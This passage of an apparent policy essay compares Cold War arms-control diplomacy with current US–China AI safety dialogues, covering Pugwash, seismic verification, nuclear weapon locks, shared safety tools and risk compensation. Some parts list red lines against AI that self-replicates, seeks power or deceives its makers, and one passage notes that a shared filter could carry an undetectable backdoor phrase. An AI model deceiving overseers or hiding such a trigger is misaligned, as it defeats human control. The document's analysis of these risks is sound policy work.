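So far AI safety in China has mostly escaped this treatment. Zeng signed an American open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and he still sits on a national committee for AI governance. Yao had signed joint warnings with Western scientists before Xi sent him a public letter of praise in June 2024, though the letter honoured his teaching and research. After Framework 1.0 came out, experts from a national laboratory wrote in a journal overseen by a state security body and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer based in Canada who warns of the technology's dangers. Hinton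 also attended CnAISDA's Shanghai meeting, where a deputy mayor spoke. In May 2026 Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reported in Chinese, under its founder's name, on a statement he had signed with foreign scientists in London.

These people's experience is poor evidence that others are safe. They were already eminent when they spoke about AI risk, and there would be no record of a young researcher who kept quiet for fear of suspicion. Attitudes could also change quickly, especially now that the Chinese government restricts foreign travel by AI staff and the US government accuses Chinese companies of theft.

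The danger to Chinese advocates seems to depend on what the foreigners do. Publishing a test or a technical warning has caused them no visible trouble, even when the author supports chip controls. Paying a Chinese group is riskier, because the law on foreign non-profits gives the police some authority over it. A foreign government would probably do the most harm by publicly praising Zeng or Yao as an ally, since both owe their influence to officials who regard them as loyal.

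## Scientists' meetings and joint experiments between adversaries

Zeng and Yao are useful in an unofficial dialogue because they can talk to both foreign scientists and their own officials. The experts in such talks don't speak for their governments (Track 2), though officials sometimes attend in a private capacity (Track 1.5). In the simplest version, the experts agree on a technical point, then persuade someone at home who can act on it.

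Experts can argue for a proposal in a published paper, but when they meet repeatedly, they can also answer objections one by one and explain why the proposal would suit the other country too. The effect of these meetings is hard to measure because nobody can assign governments to talks at random, and rivals may talk more when relations are already improving. Most evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and historians have studied those from the Cold War most closely.

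### The case against missile defences

The Pugwash Conferences are named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other.

By the early 1960s both countries were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists came to think that these defences would make war more likely. As an invented example, suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and would be deterred from attacking by the prospect of 100 landing on its cities. A surprise attack would destroy 85 percent of the victim's warheads and leave 150 for a reply, so both sides are deterred. Then one side builds a defence that can shoot down 200 warheads. This is little use against all 1,000, but it would stop the 150 that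 survive a surprise attack. In a crisis the defended country would have a reason to strike first, and its rival would have a reason to strike even sooner. Missile defences could also speed up the arms race, because the rival could restore the balance by building another 1,000 warheads. Of its 2,000 warheads, 300 would then survive a surprise attack, and 100 of those would get through the defence.

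According to the political scientist Emanuel Adler, this reasoning originated in the United States. Physicists, economists and strategists developed it around 1960, partly in a Harvard and MIT seminar whose members included Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger. They persuaded officials in their own government, which later based its negotiations with Moscow on the idea. Adler therefore gives much of the credit to a national group of experts, and Pugwash was only one of the routes by which the group's ideas reached the Soviet Union.

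Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* used Russian archives and interviews to study the Soviet side, and concluded that foreign scientists and activists had at times played a crucial role. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* re-examined his evidence to inform people who might fund similar talks. At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, two American physicists argued for limiting missile defences. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings with American scientists. Those meetings took place outside the main conferences, but the conferences had made them possible.

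Soviet policy took longer to change. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the case against missile defences to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. A year later Moscow agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy* (Kaufman, 1994) cites a May 1969 article in a Soviet military journal that made the argument about crises. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

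That September Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report that credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes the report from the archive of the Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov was describing his own programme to his superiors, so he had a reason to overstate its influence.

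### Cost, parity and leaders' interests

Both governments had reasons to limit missile defences that had little or nothing to do with Pugwash. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the American position largely to domestic politics. President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive new arms race during the Vietnam War. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted 12 sites because he thought American electronics would produce a better system than the Soviet Union could build. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage, which passed only with the vice president's vote.

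Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When he later believed that Congress would fund four sites, his department proposed four for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. He supported limits without accepting the scientists' argument. But American scientists did affect the result at home, since several had testified against the system in Congress.

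Historians have proposed several explanations for the Soviet decision.

- Cost weighed more heavily on the Soviet Union, which had the smaller economy.
- Parity made talks more attractive. By the end of 1969 the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, and *The New Balance in Asia* argues that awareness of this increased Moscow's interest in negotiating.
- Soviet leaders may have decided that no missile defence would work, in which case they gave up nothing. They also had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes that Nixon and Kissinger knew the American programme worried them.
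- Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement of some kind, to improve relations with Washington.

Kaufman adds that civilian leaders could force a change on the military when they had what he calls a "policy handle", a way of redefining an issue so that it was no longer only the generals' business. Scientists could have supplied one by arguing that a weapon made war more likely, which would make it a matter for politicians too. But Soviet leaders could also have heard this argument from American officials, and some Soviet scientists reached it without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership in July 1967 to accept the American proposal.

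Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and would have agreed to the treaty anyway. In the other, they were still hopeful about it, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. A reader pointed out that these even odds are hard to square with calling the case a "big win" for unofficial dialogue. There is strong evidence that Americans changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, but only about an even chance that this affected the treaty.

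The case is also unrepresentative, since people study it because it is famous. Rani replies that a few big successes may account for most of the value of such talks, so it makes sense to study the best case. But she also thinks the treaty itself did little to slow the arms race, because neither country was about to build a large defence and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing fast.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

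In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding bombs in huge underground caverns, which they said would weaken the seismic signal 300-fold.

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, became a close adviser to Gorbachev after they travelled to Britain together in 1984. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a workshop that Velikhov helped organise in Moscow in May 1986. The paper is by three physicists who took part in what followed. One of them, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group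 and the Academy set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement.

American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They put the permanent instruments 100 metres down boreholes to avoid surface noise, and chose ones that could record unusually high frequencies, which can reveal a small explosion even during an earthquake. In September 1979, waves from a half-kiloton Soviet test and a distant earthquake were recorded in Norway at the same time. The earthquake dominated the lower frequencies, but the test stood out clearly at higher ones.

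The team also set off chemical explosions to find out how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This mattered because a treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude *m* with a formula of roughly this form, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

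*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the geology. It is about 4.45 at Semipalatinsk and about 0.4 lower in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who wrongly used the Nevada constant would calculate a yield of about 510 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

At first the stations had no nuclear tests to record because the Soviet Union had stopped testing. When it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. Still, the project put foreigners with scientific equipment close to one of the most secret places in the country. Evangelista counts the Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes of scientists and activists who worked across borders.

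The project also influenced politicians in the United States. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues attribute the vote largely to the Soviet display of openness, though they were themselves part of the campaign. It took another six years for enough senators to vote to stop testing, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

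In 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress and several American experts to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the US government said broke the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. But it was an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty did not allow one. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government began to tear down the radar.

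### What the Joint Verification Experiment added

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, official Soviet and American teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviets monitored a test in Nevada on 17 August, and the Americans monitored one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Besides using seismometers, the Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and equipment on the surface recorded how fast the intact part shortened. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, so the measurement gives the yield without assumptions about how seismic waves travel to distant stations.

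Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of rivals advancing arms control by working together on verification. In June 1990 the two governments signed new inspection rules based on these methods, and the 150-kiloton limit came into force that December, 16 years after they agreed to it.

The unofficial project probably made the official one easier, because the Soviet authorities had already let Americans work near Semipalatinsk and had suffered no harm from it. But Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see the cable method in March 1986, two months before Cochran and Velikhov made their agreement. Cochran's group wanted to show that a complete ban could be verified, while the Reagan administration wanted to verify a limit that let it continue testing.

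### Two ideas from the later workshops

Unofficial workshops continued as the Soviet Union collapsed, and one of them led to an unusually clear case of a scientist influencing a rival state. In Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written about uranium markets, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviets dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister, liked the idea, and so did members of Congress and the Clinton administration. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion. The uranium supplied about half the fuel used by American nuclear power stations.

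Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland showed that traces of other elements in a reactor's graphite reveal how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American government laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but according to von Hippel and colleagues, no arms control agreement has yet used it.

### Johnston's findings on China

China joined the main international disarmament conference only in 1980, and over the next two decades its scientists and diplomats met foreign specialists regularly. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, studied whether this contact had changed Chinese positions or only the words officials used. In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), he found that China had developed a community of arms control experts who used Western concepts, but that most changes in policy were tactical. China mainly accepted commitments that required it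 to give up little or that it would have been embarrassed to refuse, and its leaders continued to see international politics as a contest for power.

In *Social States* (2008), Johnston distinguished three ways in which contact can change a government's behaviour. One is mimicry, as when Chinese diplomats new to the disarmament conference copied its procedures and language, and their government set up offices to handle the work. Another is persuasion, which he found mainly among foreign ministry officials who attended a regional security forum in South-East Asia and then argued at home for more such talks.

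The third is social influence, in which a government acts to win approval or avoid criticism. Johnston's main example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China signed in September 1996. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve China's disadvantage. Nobody paid China to sign or threatened it with sanctions. Johnston concludes that Chinese leaders did not want China to be seen as the country that had blocked the treaty.

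Contact with foreigners therefore changed more than the vocabulary China used, but China made its largest concession, signing the nuclear test ban, more out of concern for its reputation than because of technical arguments. The concession may also have been smaller than it looks, because China kept testing until two months before it signed and may by then have collected much of the data it needed.

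### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises, are the nearest equivalent to Pugwash in AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Geoffrey Hinton joined later meetings. Each of the first four meetings produced a statement.

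| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks, or deceives its makers or regulators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and independent research on verification |
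| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on keeping advanced AI under human control |

Siddiqui and colleagues call the first two significant, though Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum. The most likely effect on policy is the similar warning in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, but its drafters could also have taken the idea from OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4.

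The Venice meeting probably doesn't explain why China's national emergency plan covered AI safety five months later, because the Communist Party's leadership had called for supervision of AI safety two months before the meeting. No leading developer is known to have promised a third of its research budget to safety, and no public evidence shows that any company in either country has delayed a model because of the statements.

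### Unofficial talks on AI and nuclear weapons

Other dialogues have focused on military AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security. Former officials lead both sides. Fu Ying headed the Chinese group, and the Americans have included John Allen, a retired general, and Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023. The participants discussed how to keep people in control of AI-enabled weapons, including where nuclear weapons were involved, well before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

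This order of events fits the theory of unofficial dialogue, but the American government did not need the dialogue to think of the idea. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official openly urged China and Russia to do the same. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials see that the proposal was not a trap. Only records or interviews from the Chinese side could show whether they did, and none have been published.

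Companies have held quieter meetings. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions sent people, but the largest Chinese AI companies did not, so their model developers would have had to hear about the discussions second-hand.

Kissinger spoke directly to Xi Jinping, which few other private citizens could have done. Siddiqui and colleagues record that when the two met in Beijing in July 2023, their discussions stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks.

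### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included people from the leading American companies and from Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It recommends that rivals share work that gives neither an advantage, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with safety information. The group published a new edition in 2026. Because the Consensus is a research agenda, its influence would show up in which projects laboratories fund, and nobody has yet traced a funding change to it.

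The *International AI Safety Report* has a stronger connection to governments, including China's, because about 30 of them nominate members of its advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but independent experts decide what the report contains, and they make no policy recommendations. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes weakens the text but makes it hard for them to disown it later. Chinese officials never approved the AI report that way, but they would still find it harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda because a Chinese nominee sits on its panel and two Tsinghua professors are among its advisers.

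### When unofficial contacts have worked

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases: access to leaders, allies at home, a specific proposal and a receptive moment.

| Case | Access and allies | Proposal | Moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences | Soviet scientists with links to Brezhnev and Kosygin; opponents of ABMs in Congress | Limit defences on both sides | Both governments wanted an arms agreement | A treaty, perhaps partly thanks to scientists |
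| Seismic stations | Velikhov, through Gorbachev | Three stations around each test site | Gorbachev had stopped testing and wanted Reagan to follow | Work on the stations began within two months |
| Warhead uranium | Mikhailov; senators and Clinton officials | Dilute the uranium and sell it as fuel | Russia needed money | 500 tons diluted |
| AI red lines | Yao, Zeng and other Chinese advisers | Ban broad kinds of behaviour | Growing interest in Beijing, resistance in Washington | Similar words in Chinese guidance |
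| AI and nuclear weapons | Former officials on both sides | Keep human control over nuclear use | Washington already wanted this | A leaders' statement, with the talks' part in it unknown |

Of the conditions for influence, scientists have the least control over when leaders are receptive. Rani thinks Pugwash could influence Soviet leaders only because they already had other reasons to favour limits. This also makes influence harder to prove, since a leader ready to accept a proposal might have come up with it without help.

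Scientists have more control over how specific a proposal is. Velikhov could ask his government for permission to install three stations. The Beijing red line against AI that improves itself leaves an official with much more to settle, such as which tests would detect a violation and who would run them. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to help develop their next models, a practice that one reading of the red line would forbid.

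Evangelista doubts that the Soviet lessons fully apply to China. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, whereas China's has been growing, so cost is a weaker reason for restraint. Soviet scientists who met Americans had rare information to offer, but contact between Chinese and American researchers is common. He also questions whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access to leaders, and whether leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Some AI scientists evidently do have access. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025. But Zheng was not a convener of the International Dialogues, and a foreign scientist who persuades Yao has not necessarily persuaded the next person to brief the Politburo. China's new travel restrictions may also make it harder for its AI researchers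 to attend repeated meetings like those that persuaded the head of the Soviet delegation in 1964.

### Participants who speak for the state

Critics object that experts from a closed political system aren't free to disagree with their government. An American may mistake an official position for a colleague's own view, and reveal his own side's thinking in the discussion. The Soviet record gives this some support. The government chose and watched the Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash, one of whom worked for the KGB, and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda.

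Official supervision can also help an idea reach the leadership. Evangelista suggests that the KGB man may have reported on the meetings directly to the leadership. Millionshchikov thought the meetings mattered because participants could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with these problems. An expert with no official connections may be freer to speak but less useful for getting an argument to Soviet or Chinese leaders.

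Soviet delegates sometimes disagreed with each other. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. Delegates had to satisfy their government and keep the trust of Western scientists, and some managed both.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after the Soviet system opened up in 1989, scientists and activists were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out. In a centralised state, one adviser with the leader's confidence can achieve a great deal, as Velikhov did in a weekend. In the United States, campaigners against nuclear testing could lobby freely, but took six years to get from a House vote to a law.

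The objection that scientists may not be speaking freely is weaker when the two sides can measure something together. A seismometer records an explosion whether or not the scientist beside it can speak freely, and visitors to the Krasnoyarsk radar could see where it stood, whatever their hosts said about it. The objection is stronger in AI, because a Chinese professor's assurance that a laboratory isn't training a model to copy itself is much harder to check.

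American participants can also mislead, simply because they don't speak for their government. According to a Physics Today review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, American and Soviet institutions tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". A Chinese official who hears Bengio and Russell call for international red lines could easily overestimate their support in Washington, where the White House science adviser has rejected centralised international governance of AI.

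## Giving safety technology to an adversary

In the early 1960s the US government told the Soviet Union how to put a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Unlike the Pugwash scientists' efforts to persuade the Soviets to rethink missile defences, this was an attempt to change their equipment. US officials acted out of self-interest, since they wanted the weapons aimed at American cities to be harder to fire without orders.

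### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The first PALs were electromechanical switches that interrupted the arming circuit. Soldiers could guard and load a weapon without knowing its code, and headquarters would send the code only after the president had authorised an attack. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief with enough time could try them all. Later PALs used six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after a limited number of wrong entries. With ten attempts at a six-digit code, for example, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Engineers also built the later locks deep into the warhead, so nobody could bypass them without taking the weapon apart.

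The Americans first wanted these locks, called PALs, for their own weapons. In late 1960, a group from Congress visited NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American soldier. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Some commanders disliked the idea because a weapon would be useless in a war if its code failed to arrive. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that the Air Force had for years kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

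An incident during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows why locks on Soviet nuclear weapons mattered to Americans. US Navy destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo before other officers calmed him down. If the torpedo had been fitted with a permissive action link (PAL), he would also have needed a code from Moscow to arm it.

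A PAL does not increase a weapon's range or explosive power, so the United States lost little by sharing the idea. Bucknall and colleagues note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan.

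Whether the disclosure changed Soviet weapons is less certain. Soviet engineers did develop coded locks, but Soviet leaders may well have wanted them even without the disclosure. They had never trusted their officers with nuclear weapons and had at first put the KGB in charge of guarding warheads.

### Ding's four cases

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, compared this decision with three later ones. He wanted to know why the United States helped some rivals protect their nuclear weapons and not others.

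| Years | Rival | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | Soviet Union | Basic | Shared |
| 1990–99 | China | Complex | Withheld |
| 1998–2003 | Pakistan | Complex | Withheld |
| 1994–2007 | Russia | Complex | Shared |

China received some American help with civilian nuclear matters. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos until 1997, traces this help to the political opening of the early 1970s and describes China as a latecomer eager to learn (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began a formal exchange, but it did not extend to advanced warhead locks. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange ended.

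Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani warhead, and they discussed giving Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that they had decided against it and had instead spent almost $100 million on items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. Pakistani officials were also worried that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling the weapon.

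The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their counterparts in Russia in February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In December 1994 the American and Russian governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Weapons engineers from both countries then worked together on this for more than a decade.

### Complexity and contact between engineers

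Ding first points to the complexity of the technology. An engineer who hears that an early PAL is a coded switch in the arming circuit can design one. The later locks were part of the warhead, and building them took tacit knowledge as well as a design, so sharing one required time from people with experience building them.

This kind of help makes both governments nervous. An American who explains how a modern permissive action link (PAL) resists tampering also gives the listener ideas about how to defeat it. The other side has to describe its warhead so that the lock will fit, which may reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Regular contact between engineers can reduce these fears. They can start with harmless subjects, such as how to protect a warhead from fire during transport, and learn which questions the other side will not answer. American and Russian engineers had nearly three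 years of such contact before the 1994 agreement, while Pakistani engineers had hardly any with the Americans.

Four cases can make an explanation plausible but cannot rule out the alternatives. Politics could explain the three later decisions just as well. Russia in the 1990s was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington, and Congress was paying to secure Russian weapons. China was under American sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, so government lawyers had reason to object to sharing even simple PALs. Good relations may have led to both the contact between engineers and the willingness to share.

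The Soviet case is difficult for this political explanation, because the Americans shared PALs between the building of the Berlin Wall and the aftermath of the Cuban crisis. Ding's theory has difficulty with the Chinese case, because American and Chinese laboratories did have contact. He has to hold that there was too little of it, but the theory does not specify in advance how much is enough. It also explains only why the United States shared or withheld a technology. It does not address whether a rival's weapons became safer as a result, and Pakistan has since said that it developed code locks by itself.

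Contact may matter, but little of it remains between the United States and China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on keeping nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. The two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

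### AI safety work that travels as an idea

With some AI safety measures, as with an early PAL, the principle is most of what a rival needs. A Chinese developer that hears of staged release, or of leaving pathogen data out of training, can work out how to do it. Other measures are more like later PALs, in that a rival needs much more than the principle.

| Safety work | What the recipient needs | What the giver may expose |
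|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds, staged release | A description | Almost nothing |
| Standard test questions | A file | The questions, which a developer could train on |
| A filter that detects dangerous requests | The filter, then adjustment to its own model and users | Examples of what counts as dangerous |
| Monitoring for misuse | Experienced staff and records of real attacks | Customers' data and gaps in its own defences |
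| Tests for help with advanced weapons | Specialists, some with security clearances | Knowledge about the weapons |
| Tests for loss of control before release | Methods and staff, with access to the recipient's unreleased model | How it tests its own models, and what those tests miss |

AI filters differ from hardware in one respect, because a company that publishes a trained filter passes on much of its engineers' skill, while a government cannot send a warhead engineer's experience to Moscow. In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a language model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Alibaba released a similar model, Qwen3Guard, in 2025. Its categories of unsafe content include violence, self-harm and "politically sensitive topics". Alibaba did not need Meta's staff to build it, and the political category gave it a purpose that Llama Guard lacked.

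A published filter also avoids some of the suspicion that Pakistani officials felt about American locks, since a Chinese company can run it on its own servers and test it as much as it likes. The company still cannot rule out that someone trained the filter to ignore a secret phrase, because researchers have no reliable way to find such a backdoor in a large model. An American company would have the same worry about a Chinese filter.

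Monitoring is much harder to pass on. A team that has spent two years watching people misuse a chatbot learns which patterns of requests deserve attention, but it can't give a foreign company the customer conversations it learned from. Loss-of-control tests raise a similar problem, except that the recipient holds the confidential information. If American testers helped examine an unreleased Chinese model, they would learn how good it was, which both its developer and Beijing would want to keep secret.

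RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from PALs. It accepts that the United States may again want to keep a competitor safer out of self-interest, but suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reporting are safer choices than technical cooperation. It also says that experts need to be in contact now if their governments are to cooperate later. These two recommendations are hard to combine in practice, because the engineers in the Russian case built trust by working on technical problems together.

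### Four areas of research and the risks of sharing them

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more detailed way to choose. For each of four areas of safety research proposed for cooperation, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a partner a way to do harm.

| Area | Dangerous capabilities | Relative gain for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
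|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unaffected | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass inspection |
| Shared protocols | Unaffected if they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable | None directly, but states may bend standards to their interests |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but hard to conceal on a shared system | Depends on what the partners build on | Misused computing power, backdoors |
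| Evaluations | Little direct effect | Possible, through better ways to draw out a model's abilities | Likely for cyberattack or weapons | Small for test questions, larger for joint testing |

Verification tools are relatively safe to share with an adversary because they check a claim that one side has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and proving the claim does not improve the model. Inspectors might still see too much. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting this. Under the treaty, states flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew beforehand what the other could see. The partners could guard against hidden flaws in the tools by developing them in public and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

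Shared protocols are written procedures or standards, for example on what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold, or on what counts as an AI incident. If they only record what both sides already know, neither side gives anything away. The main danger is political, because companies and governments often use standards bodies to promote their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese firms that won approval for international telecommunications standards that suited them, but they regard this as the exception and think the leading standards bodies still work.

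The other two areas, infrastructure and evaluations, cover a wide range of activities. Infrastructure includes harmless software for running tests, such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute gives away, but also a shared computing cluster that a partner could use to train something dangerous. Evaluations have a less obvious problem, which is that the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full abilities may also be useful to its developer. Adding the words "think step by step" to a prompt, for instance, improved models' performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for somebody who wants a model to have that ability.

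These are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues say that their preference for verification and protocols is no reason to avoid the other areas. They also left out the benefits. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to share partly because it contains so little that is new, and Chinese institutions have already copied much of this kind of material from published American policies without formal cooperation. Verification is a stronger candidate for cooperation, because a rival has to help design the tools before it will trust them. Bucknall and colleagues disagree here with RAND, which would rather avoid technical cooperation.

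### When safer methods lead to more speed

Apart from concerns about secrecy, some people objected to giving Pakistan PALs because good locks might have made its generals comfortable with keeping complete weapons near the Indian border. Pakistan was thought to keep its warheads partly disassembled, which made them hard to steal or to fire in haste.

Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risks when they feel safer. In the 1980s, Munich taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them, and had about as many accidents. Compensation is often only partial. Seat belts, for example, still save lives. However, an AI developer's competitors may use a new safety method to move faster, which puts pressure on the developer to do the same.

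A simple formula shows what is at stake:

risk = speed / safety productivity

Here, "speed" means how fast a developer builds and releases more powerful models, and "safety productivity" means how much protection its methods give at a given speed. The numbers are invented.

| Safety productivity | Speed | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% |

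In this example, a new method doubles safety productivity. If developers keep to their old speed, the risk halves. If they go 50% faster, they lose half of that improvement, and if they double their speed, they lose all of it. If they go faster still, the risk is higher than it was before the method. The formula does not predict how much faster they will go, which depends on how much they gain from speed and how much they fear a disaster.

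Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built by the political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues, in which every company learns of the same safety breakthrough. Each company can use it either to make its planned system safer or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Competition can push companies so far towards the second option that the safety benefit disappears. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds such models, adds that risk would rise only under quite restrictive assumptions and that this is unlikely in practice.

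The breakthrough does reduce risk if companies are already going about as fast as they can, because they cannot turn the extra safety into extra performance. A new method therefore helps most among reckless companies and may help least among companies that had been holding back out of caution.

Because chips are scarce in China, computing power may limit training there more than in the United States. A safety method would then be more likely to make Chinese models safer than to speed up their development. But a company that trusts its safeguards can also take more risk without a larger training run, by giving an existing model access to customers' bank accounts or letting it work unsupervised for longer.

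### Racing to be first

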